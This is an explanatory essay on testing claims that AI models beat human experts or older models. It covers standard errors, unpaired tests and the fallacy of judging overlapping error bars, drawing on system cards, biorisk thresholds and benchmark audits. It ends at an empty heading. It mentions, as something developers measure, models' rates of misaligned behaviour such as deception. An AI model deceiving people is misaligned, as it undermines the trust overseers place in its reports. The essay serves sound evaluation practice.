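# Testing claims that an AI system beats human experts or a safer baseline

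## What these claims say and the statistics needed to check them

When an AI developer releases a new language model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran on the model and the risks it thinks the model poses. Many of the results compare the model with human experts, people who have the model's help with people who do not, or the new model with an older one. Each claim is about the gap between two measured numbers, and because both numbers are uncertain, the gap is uncertain too. Statisticians have standard ways to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce, but developers often publish only the two numbers.

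In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for the AI model Claude Mythos 5 that the model had scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions, "well above" an expert average of 0.221. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of questions or a margin of error for either figure.

"The model beats experts" follows from these scores only if several things are true. The model's 0.56 has to reflect its ability and not a lucky draw of questions. The experts' 0.221 has to be a fair estimate of what virologists can do. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that this figure is an average over particular people, who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. The model and the experts need comparable questions and conditions. Doing well on the test also has to be a large part of what people mean by expertise in virology. Statistical methods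 can estimate how far luck might explain the two scores, but they can't show whether the test measures expertise, and adding more questions of the same type doesn't help with that.

### Three kinds of claim

The virology result compares a model with experts. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar claim outside biology. It reports that the Astra model beat a human baseline (the performance it was compared with) for efficient play on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and describes this as effectively human parity. The 96% is the share of levels on which Astra beat the baseline, not an average score, and a reader has to know which of the two a developer is reporting before testing the claim.

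Other claims are about how much access to a model improves people's performance, which is called uplift. To measure it, researchers give some participants access to the model, withhold it from others, and compare their results. For its June card, Anthropic ran a trial on chemical risk in which seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with the internet only. A trial like this can show uplift even on tasks the model would fail on its own, because people can correct its mistakes. It can also show no uplift from a model with excellent test scores, if people can't get the good answers out of it.

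The remaining kind of claim compares a model with an earlier or safer one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's election-integrity results were slightly lower than those of its predecessor, Opus 5, "but within the margin of error". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the launch announcement for those two models, describes Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, as low and similar to that of the older Opus 4.8. Such claims often assert that there is no important difference between the models, which requires different evidence than a claim that one exists.

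Real decisions depend on all three. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and so applies real-time filters, access controls and security against theft of the model. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also put extra biology filters on Fable 5, the general-release version of the same model.

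CB-1 is in effect an uplift claim, meaning a claim about what people can do with the model's help, while the virology score compares the model itself with experts. Anthropic counts a model's virology result as notable once it reaches the expert average of 0.221, but it takes a further argument to infer from that result what a person with an undergraduate degree could accomplish with the model's help.

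Comparisons with earlier models matter because they determine how much new scrutiny a model gets. Anthropic's policy requires a published risk analysis for any model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks the company has already publicly analyzed. The risk assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. If that finding is wrong, the assessment is less reassuring.

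No single score settles these claims. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision, and it relied heavily on the opinions of experts who had worked with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the company's conclusion on CB-2 but objected that it rested on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. The question seems fair, because without an answer, even a perfectly measured difference has no agreed consequence.

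### Scores, samples and standard errors

An item is one question, task or case on which a system or a person gets a mark. A score is the average of those marks. If every answer is either right or wrong, a score of 0.56 means that 56% of the answers were right.

The items on a test are a sample from a population of items, meaning all the questions that could have served equally well. Readers usually want to know how the model would do on that population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) builds its method on this idea. It treats an evaluation as an experiment in which the test's questions are random draws from a very large, unseen population, and it defines the model's true score as its average over that population. The observed score is an estimate of the true score, and another draw of questions would have given a somewhat different one.

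The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For right-or-wrong items it depends only on the score p and the number of items n:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The virology test has 322 questions, according to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* by SecureBio, which helped build the test. Suppose Anthropic ran all of them once. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.56 × 0.44, or 0.2464. Dividing by 322 gives 0.000765, and the square root of that is 0.028. So the score of 0.56 is typically off by about three percentage points in either direction, just because of which questions happened to be on the test.

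The standard error can be used to calculate a 95% confidence interval. With a reasonably large number of items, estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The interval is 0.56 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.028, or about 0.51 to 0.61. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew their own 322 questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true score.

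Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root. The formula applies only to answers marked right or wrong. For tests that give partial credit, Miller computes the standard error from the spread of the marks. Miller also notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

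In practice, nobody draws questions at random from an infinite pool. SecureBio describes how 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review, editing and testing on non-experts. The population is therefore something like the questions that similar virologists would write and that would pass the same review and testing, not virology as a whole. The standard error measures only the sampling uncertainty within that population.

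Even if two models give the same answers every time, one can outscore the other by luck, because the scores depend on which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and neither would change an answer if asked again. B is still not reliably better. On new sets of 100 questions, a model that knows half the answers in the population would average 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5 from set to set, so a gap of 2 is not unusual. Wang calls this variation data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different occasions.

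The sampling view is wrong when only a fixed list of items matters. Wang mentions a driving-theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know only those answers, and attempts to solve particular open problems in mathematics. If a model proves an important conjecture, the result matters even though the sample size is one. In such cases there is no data noise, and only prediction noise remains.

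It isn't always obvious which case applies. One of Anthropic's automated biology tests covers ten pathogens, and Mythos 5 succeeded on 2 of them. If those ten are all the pathogens of concern, the only uncertainty is whether the model would succeed on the same ones next time. If they are a sample from a wider group, the sample is very small, and 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a few percent to about half. For most tests, including the virology test, people care about the underlying ability, so the test items should be treated as a sample.

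### Null hypotheses, p-values and the two ways to be wrong

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. The analyst then calculates the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed.

In the earlier example of 100 true-or-false questions, the null hypothesis is that the model is only guessing, so its true score is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.05. The number of standard errors between a result and the null hypothesis is called a z-score. If the model gets 52 right, its z-score is 0.4. A guesser would land at least that far from 50, in either direction, at least about 70% of the time, so the result is no evidence of knowledge. If the model gets 62 right, its z-score is 2.4 and the p-value is roughly 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant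 when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. Wang describes a z-score of 1, with a p-value of 0.32, as very weak evidence and one above 5 as beyond doubt.

The chance that the model was guessing depends partly on how plausible guessing was before the test, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that this chance is 2%.

A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. At the conventional 0.05 threshold, this happens in about one in twenty tests where the null hypothesis is true, so the risk grows with the number of comparisons in a document. With twenty independent tests and no true differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. A false negative is a failure to find a difference that does exist. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. A model with a true score of 0.55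 is slightly better than guessing, but a 100-question test would detect this at the 0.05 threshold less than one time in five.

Which mistake is worse depends on the claim. A developer that wrongly concludes its model beats experts may add unnecessary safeguards. If it wrongly concludes that a new model is no riskier than the old one, it may release a model that is more dangerous than it believes. Small studies make this second mistake easy, because a study with low power will usually find no difference even if the new model is riskier.

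### Significance, size and validity

A statistically significant difference is one that chance can't easily explain, but it may still be too small to matter. If the same guessing test had 10,000 questions instead of 100, a model that got 51.5% right would be three standard errors above the guessing level. That result would be highly significant, but the model would be useless as a source of answers. In small studies, a large and important effect can fail to reach significance. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 gave "significant uplift" over the internet-only group in its chemistry trial, but it gave no p-value with the phrase. Because the internet-only group had three people, it is safer to read "significant" in its everyday sense.

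Anthropic's September card illustrates how to judge whether a difference in scores is large enough to matter. The company had updated its virology test to support newer models' settings for how long they reason. Mythos 5 went from 0.56 on the old version to 0.59 on the new one, while Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful differences in the capabilities relevant to CB-1, which is reasonable because all four scores are far above the expert average. But the standard error of 0.028 covers only chance variation in which questions were drawn, and that is not the natural explanation for the reversal, since the update changed how the models ran. Anyone ranking the two models on this test would need to know about the reversal.

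A test also needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what people think it measures. On one of Anthropic's longer virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the company's 0.80 mark and the 0.81 scored by an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that the newer model's answers were often shorter and skipped small steps that earn credit under the grading scheme, and concluded that the model had not become less capable. That may well be right, and if so, more runs would have made the score more precise without making it a better measure of capability. But the explanation deserves a little caution, because developers have more reason to look for one when a score disappoints them.

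A sound difference in test scores need not mean a difference in real-world performance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that AI systems scored mostly below the human expert baselines on biology benchmarks in early 2023, but later scored clearly above them and approached the maximum on most of the tests. Few people would infer that AI systems now match the work of biologists to the same degree. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test results because it has observed that models tend to achieve less in real settings than on well-specified tasks. Similarly, good behavior on a safety test need not mean good behavior everywhere. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

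## Establishing who and what is being compared

Anyone testing a claimed difference between two scores first has to know who or what produced each one, and under what conditions, because statistics can't fix a comparison with the wrong people. "Experts scored 40%" could describe five professors who had a week and their usual software, or fifty crowdworkers who had a minute per question.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, provides a detailed checklist for these questions. A developer that compares its model with people must at least state how many took part, their qualifications and scores, how much time they had and which tools they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, how uncertain their score is, and how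 their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. These are rules for reporting, so a poor study can satisfy them if the developer describes it fully.

### Which people, under which conditions

McCaslin and colleagues want to know the specific fields and experience of participants described as experts, because a biologist may know nothing about the technique in question. It also matters how the participants were recruited. If they all come from one research group, their average describes that group, and adding more of its members doesn't make it representative of experts elsewhere.

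People who lack time, their usual software or a reason to try will score below their ability, which makes the model look better by comparison. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this overstates the model's risk, which is safer than understating it. But it also lets a developer advertise more skill than the model has.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much test conditions can change human scores. They had 153 people answer questions about pictures from ten published tests, varying whether people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether they read the question before or after it. Human accuracy ranged from 67% to 81% across these conditions. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who saw the picture briefly and read the question afterwards, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and had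 unlimited viewing time. The 14-point range probably overstates the problem in ordinary practice, because few test designers would limit a human baseline to 80 milliseconds. But even with unlimited viewing time, reading the question first raised accuracy by 5 points, which is enough to reverse a close result.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) documents its human baseline unusually well. The test has eight AI research problems. The participant, human or model, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing as the human baseline to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had research experience directly related to their problems and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the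 University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours overall. The people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Even giving humans and models "the same conditions" requires choosing what to equalize. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including salary, while an average attempt by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn equalized computing time but not spending, and they think models could do significantly better with the human budget. The experts had more trouble with the setup. An AI monitor that checks every proposal rejected 5.6 of theirs per attempt, mostly for vagueness, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so they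 were evidently still learning the system. Rejections used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back.

### Which items and which baseline model

Both sides should answer the same questions in the same format. The virology test on which Mythos 5 scored 0.56 has an easier version, where the test-taker picks one answer, and a harder one, where the test-taker must identify every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI used the easier version for its o3 model and reported 59%, the same as for the older o1. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's figures did not show.

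Giving people and models different formats of a test also distorts comparisons between them. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to a chart of Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption, but the chart probably still makes Gemini look better against virologists than it would if both had taken the same version.

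Sometimes the two sides are given the same items but scored on different ones. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight TasteVal problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn rescored everyone, including the human baseline, on the remaining seven. The model's multiplier fell only from 2.30 to 2.25. Without that check, a reader couldn't rule out that the model had skipped a problem it would have done badly on.

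When the baseline is another model, its version, settings and prompts matter as much as recruitment and pay do for people. In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. The two figures may not cover the same problems, since the analysis of reasoning effort used only six of the eight. So a new model can look like a large advance on Opus 5.0 or no advance at all, depending on which setting the developer chose for Opus 5.0.

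The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives official advice on this in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should always score both models' answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. To measure each model's best performance, they may need to tune the prompts to each one. If they tune the prompts for only one model, the difference in scores reflects the tuning as well as the models' abilities.

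In safety comparisons, a model with active safeguards may refuse hazardous questions and score low without being any less capable, so readers need to know whether each model was tested with its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of a "ratcheting" effect: if a developer compares each model only with the previous one, every step can look small while the absolute level becomes alarming.

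### How the human summary changes the claim

Suppose experts' scores on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a model scores 50%. Whether the model "beats experts" depends on how the evaluator summarizes the experts' scores.

| Human summary | Typical value | Model with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median expert | 40% | 10 points ahead |
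| Better of two experts | 45.6% | 4.4 points ahead |
| 90th percentile | 52.8% | 2.8 points behind |
| Best of 57 experts | 63% | 13 points behind |

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations, so the better score averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 57 about 2.3. The expected best score therefore rises with the size of the panel, even if the people are no better. A claim that a model beat the best expert means little without the number of experts.

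Some of the best performer's lead is also luck. If each person makes one attempt, scores vary partly because people have good and bad days, and the top scorer tends to have had a good one. Even if two experts were equally able, the higher of their scores would tend to be above their true level.

A larger panel makes the estimate of the 90th percentile more precise without systematically raising it. But evaluators need a fairly large panel to estimate it, because with ten people the estimate depends almost entirely on the top one or two scorers.

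When expert scores are skewed, their mean and median can differ. If five specialists score 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 80%, their mean is 30% and their median is 20%, so a model that scores 25% is above the median but below the mean. Either summary is valid, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can decide whether the model appears to beat the experts.

Some tests use a majority vote, in which several people answer each question and the most common answer counts. Suppose five people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. A model that scores 90% could beat every member of such a group but still lose to the group's vote.

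For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the average was three (24 people over eight problems). If their results were roughly normally distributed, the baseline would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert's result. It combines different people's best attempts, so no single person achieved it. Each model's score is an average over six runs per problem. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore means that the model, on average, did better than the best of about three relevant experts, which is a stronger result than beating the average one. It doesn't show that the model beats the best researchers in the field, because a panel of three is unlikely to include them.

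The opposite comparison, between the model's best run and an average expert, would have favored the model much more. The best of six runs averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the typical run, so the model would gain a large advantage unrelated to its ability.

The 2.3 also comes from an indirect comparison with people. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models against the best runs of Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human units, because a direct multiplier doesn't capture how far a model exceeds the best human score. Their other measure ignores computing time, compares only final scores, and uses the human results directly. On that measure, Opus 5.5 scores 1.14 times the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). Both measures put the model ahead, but its lead is much smaller in final quality than in efficiency.

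### The human score is an estimate too

Charts of AI progress often show human performance as a single horizontal line, and readers look for the models above it. The line is an estimate from one panel of people, and a different panel would have produced a different estimate.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their standard with an invented study in which 15 experts average 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%) and the model averages 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%). The experts' interval is about twice as wide as the model's. A reader who treats the 62% as exact ignores the larger source of uncertainty and will declare significant differences too often. Running the model on more questions would narrow its interval but not the experts'.

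An expert score can be treated as fixed when it serves only as a threshold. Anthropic, for example, looks more closely at any model that reaches 0.221 on a virology test, and the only uncertainty in whether a model has reached that threshold is in the model's own score. But "the model outperforms virologists" is also a claim about virologists, so 0.221 is then an estimate of their performance, with its own standard error.

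TasteVal shows that even a careful analysis can omit this uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier, 1.15 to 4.37, with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. They redrew the problems and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. Redrawing the problems captures part of the luck in the human attempts, because a problem on which the experts happened to do badly will have a high multiplier. But with only eight problems and about three people on each, it is a rough substitute for redrawing the experts as well. A multiplier of 1 would mean parity, and the lower end of the interval is close enough to 1 that a modestly wider interval might include it. Two other models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, have multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals already include 1.

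### What published reports contain

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard, which all three reports predate. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and the other 7 were not met even partly in any of them. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23.

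Comparing an AI system with experts on the virology test requires both human scores and confidence intervals, but three developers each left out one of these. Google DeepMind didn't report human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't report confidence intervals.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, but they let the companies comment on the assessments before finalizing them. They also chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so other developers' reports were probably less detailed. They had the impression that reporting had improved over the years, but Anthropic's text on the virology result in June 2026 still gave an expert average without a margin of error.

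Academic papers have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. About 32% compared their results with a human baseline, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at most half of the papers with human baselines can have done so. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well.

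More recent work gives little reason to think that habits have changed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls statistics an afterthought in AI evaluation and says that people commonly judge overlapping error bars by eye. But Arawjo appears to cite the same 16% figure, so this is not a second count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that also repeats the figure, cautions that the missing analysis leaves readers unable to tell which reported differences are noise, but doesn't mean that all of them are.

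The newest audit, by Kang and colleagues, checked for human baselines in 101 papers that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Only 49 reported one. Of those, 28 gave a score without the number of participants, so a reader could begin to estimate the precision of the human score for only 21 papers. One paper stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the studies themselves may have been careful, but nobody can recover their methods from the papers.

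Official bodies have begun to address these problems. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. Its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft guidance for running such tests. The International Network's guide says that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". All of this guidance is voluntary for developers.

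### "Superhuman" scores in 2023 and since

Researchers were criticizing weak human baselines before the current generation of models. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined claims that AI systems had surpassed people at understanding language. The best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE.

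The human baselines in these comparisons were poor. On almost all the tasks, people answered only a small part of the full test used to evaluate the systems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test. Human answers were combined by majority vote on some tasks and by averaging on another. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the organizers disclosed it. Details of who the participants were or what instructions they had were often missing.

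The human samples were too small to show which side was better on either of two tasks. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best system led by 3.4 points. The standard error of the human score, using the formula for right-or-wrong answers, is about 3.1 points, nearly as large as that lead. The other task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. People scored 80.0% on 300 questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 77.7%. The standard error of the human score alone is about 2.3 points, as large as the human lead.

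The biggest change since then is in the AI itself. The "superhuman" systems of 2023 were trained for particular tests, and ChatGPT, the best-known general model, scored below the human baselines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading models have now broadly passed documented expert baselines on bounded, well-specified tasks, and that the audited parts of this record hold up. It still finds human advantages in areas such as reliability over long tasks and genuine novelty. The old objections are therefore a poor reason to dismiss today's claims in general, though they may still apply to particular ones.

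The best human baselines have also improved, and their participants are now much closer to the experts named in the claim. Crowdworkers on one of the SuperGLUE tasks earned $3.60 an hour, while Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, and the median expert worked for 67 hours. Few evaluators can afford many such experts, so there are often too few participants to give a precise average.

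### What a reader needs for a difference test

A full STREAM report would contain nearly everything a reader needs, but the minimum version would not, because it doesn't require any measure of uncertainty for the human score. To test a difference, a reader needs at least the following:

- The summary of each side, and how the evaluators calculated it. If they used the best performer, they should give every participant's score, because the top score alone reveals nothing about the spread.
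- The number of items, and whether both sides answered the same ones under the same scoring rules.
- The number of people, how many items each of them answered, and how many times the model attempted each item.
- A standard error for each side, or a confidence interval with its level, and a statement of which sources of variation it covers. For a model that answers right-or-wrong questions once each, the score and the number of questions are enough to calculate it.
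- If both sides answered the same items, the score of each side on each item, or the standard error of the difference. Without these a reader can usually still run a test, but a less sensitive one.
- The number of comparisons the evaluators made, including those they didn't highlight.

Most of this would fit in two or three sentences and a spreadsheet. For hazardous subjects, developers can publish the item scores without the questions.

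## Testing the difference instead of comparing two intervals

Suppose system A gets 180 questions right on a 300-question test (60%) and system B gets 156 right (52%). Their standard errors are 2.83 and 2.88 percentage points, so the 95% confidence intervals run from 54.5% to 65.5% for A and from 46.3% to 57.7% for B. The intervals overlap by about three points, and many readers would conclude that the systems don't differ significantly.

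That inference is a fallacy. Calculating the uncertainty of the gap itself shows that the 8-point difference is significant at the 0.05 level, though only barely.

### The unpaired test

If chance affects the two scores independently, the squares of their standard errors add up. With sA and sB for the two standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √( sA² + sB² )

The standard error of the difference between A and B is √(2.83² + 2.88²), or 4.04 points. Dividing the 8-point gap by 4.04 gives a z-score of 1.98 and a p-value of 0.048. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.04, or 0.1 to 15.9 points. This interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows that A's lead could be negligible or very large.

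A p-value this close to the threshold is weak evidence. If A had missed one more question, the p-value would have been 0.058. Some statistical software applies a small correction by default, because counts are whole numbers, and would report 0.059 for the original result. The result doesn't prove that A is better, but the evidence for a difference is a good deal stronger than the overlapping bars suggest.

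Statisticians call this an unpaired test because it ignores which questions each system got right. It needs only the two scores and their standard errors, so a reader can run it without the per-question scores that a more sensitive paired test requires.

### Why overlap misleads

Two 95% intervals separate only if the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of the two margins, 1.96 × (sA + sB). The difference is significant if the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(sA² + sB²), which is always smaller for the same reason that the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides combined.

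If both standard errors equal s, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates reaches 3.92s, but the difference is already significant at 2.77s. At any gap between those values, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. For A and B, that range is 7.9 to 11.2 points.

If A and B have the same true score somewhere in the overlap, A must have been fairly lucky and B fairly unlucky. Either is unremarkable, but both happening together is less likely than either alone.

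When two 95% intervals of equal length touch, the z-score of the difference is 3.92/√2, or 2.77, and in large samples the p-value is about 0.006. A reader who waits for the intervals to separate is therefore using a threshold of about 0.006 while believing it is 0.05. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) explain in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* that this method produces fewer false positives than the standard test but misses real differences more often. With equal standard errors, a study that has an 80% chance of detecting a difference with the standard test has only a 51% chance of producing separate intervals.

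When the standard errors are equal, requiring that the two intervals do not overlap takes twice as much data to confirm the same gap as testing the difference. *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* (Ryan and Leadbetter, 2002) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 65% and 40% of people give some answer. The difference is significant with 30 people per group, but the intervals still overlap with 57 per group.

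Ryan and Leadbetter also give a real example from a survey of Texas schoolchildren about bicycle helmets. About 67% of the younger pupils and 42% of the older ones agreed that students must wear helmets. The two intervals overlapped by 0.3 percentage points, yet the p-value for the difference was 0.0099.

STREAM's invented study of 15 experts and a model is another example. The experts' interval starts at 51.7% and the model's ends at 52.5%, so they overlap. The intervals imply standard errors of about 5.3 points for the experts and 2.7 for the model, which give a standard error of 5.9 for the difference. The gap of 14.7 points has a z-score of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. This is approximate with only 15 experts, but a reader who relied on the overlap would miss a fairly clear human lead.

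This fallacy is old and persistent. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) notes that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 health-science articles that treated touching intervals as the boundary of significance. It also cites direct evidence that many leading researchers in medicine, psychology and neuroscience misread overlapping error bars.

AI evaluators make the same argument. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by users' votes on which of two models gave the better answer. Critics had complained that one model, submitted twice, could receive quite different scores. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), had overlapping intervals and so differed only by noise. The conclusion was reasonable, since the gap of 15 has a standard error of about 17 and a p-value of about 0.4. But the overlap didn't establish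 it, because the intervals would still have overlapped with a gap of 40, which would have had a p-value of about 0.02.

In safety comparisons, the fallacy favors the developer because it makes a new model look no different from an old one. Anthropic calls the drop in Opus 5.5's election-integrity results "within the margin of error", which could mean the margin of each score or of the difference between them, and readers need to know which.

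### When the intervals don't overlap

The shortcut is safe in one direction. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, even if the two scores are correlated. The general formula for the standard error of a difference includes the correlation r between the two estimates:

standard error of the difference = √( sA² + sB² − 2 × r × sA × sB )

A positive correlation, which is typical when two systems answer the same questions, makes the standard error of the difference smaller. The standard error is largest when r = −1, where the expression under the root becomes (sA + sB)² and the standard error is sA + sB. If the two intervals don't overlap, the gap exceeds 1.96 × (sA + sB), so it also exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference, whatever the correlation.

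This holds only if each standard error is right. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as independent gave tiny intervals that clearly separated the models. But when they treated the subjects as the sample, to see how the models would compare on new subjects, the same scores had overlapping intervals, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

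### Errors in the opposite direction

Readers find too many differences when they treat the human score as an exact line on a chart and check only whether the model's 95% error bar misses it. If the model and human scores each have a standard error of s, the bar misses the line once the gap exceeds 1.96s. But the standard error of the difference is 1.41s, so a gap of 1.96s gives a z-score of only 1.39. If the model and the humans were equally good, the bar would miss the line about 17% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. If the human standard error is twice the model's, as in the STREAM example, the false-positive rate rises to 38%.

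Suppose B's 52% were a human score based on 300 answers and A had scored 58%. The p-value for the difference would be 0.14, but a reader might still conclude that A beats humans because A's interval would start at 52.4%, just above the human score.

Readers make the same mistake when they compare the gap between two models' scores with the error margin of one of them. Wang points out that Meta's report on Llama 3 gives margins of around 7 points for scores on a programming test with 164 questions. Two such scores must be √2 × 7, or about 10, points apart to be significantly different in an unpaired test, and many of the gaps in the report are smaller than that.

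A subtler error is to test two results separately and conclude that they differ because only one is significant. Suppose that in one trial, people with a new model score 25 points higher than people without it, with a standard error of 10. In an earlier trial of the same size, an older model raised scores by 10 points, also with a standard error of 10. The new model's uplift is significant (z = 2.5, p = 0.01) and the older model's is not (z = 1, p = 0.32). These two tests don't establish that the older model gave no uplift, or that the risk has increased.

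But the difference between the two uplifts is 15 points with a standard error of 14, so its z-score is about 1.1 and its p-value is 0.29. The data are quite compatible with both models giving the same uplift. Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, and stress that it goes beyond the arbitrariness of any threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, shows that the problem affects p-values that look very different, as well as pairs like 0.048 and 0.052, which everyone accepts are practically the same. Results with p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 have z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from two identical experiments, they differ by 1.53 standard errors of a single result, but by only 1.08 standard errors of the difference.

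A developer that tests each model against a control group and records "uplift" or "no uplift" can mistake chance variation between trials for a sudden jump in risk. It can also miss a real increase if both models' results fall short of significance but one comes much closer. To claim a change between models, the developer has to test the difference between their results directly.

### Rules for reading charts by eye

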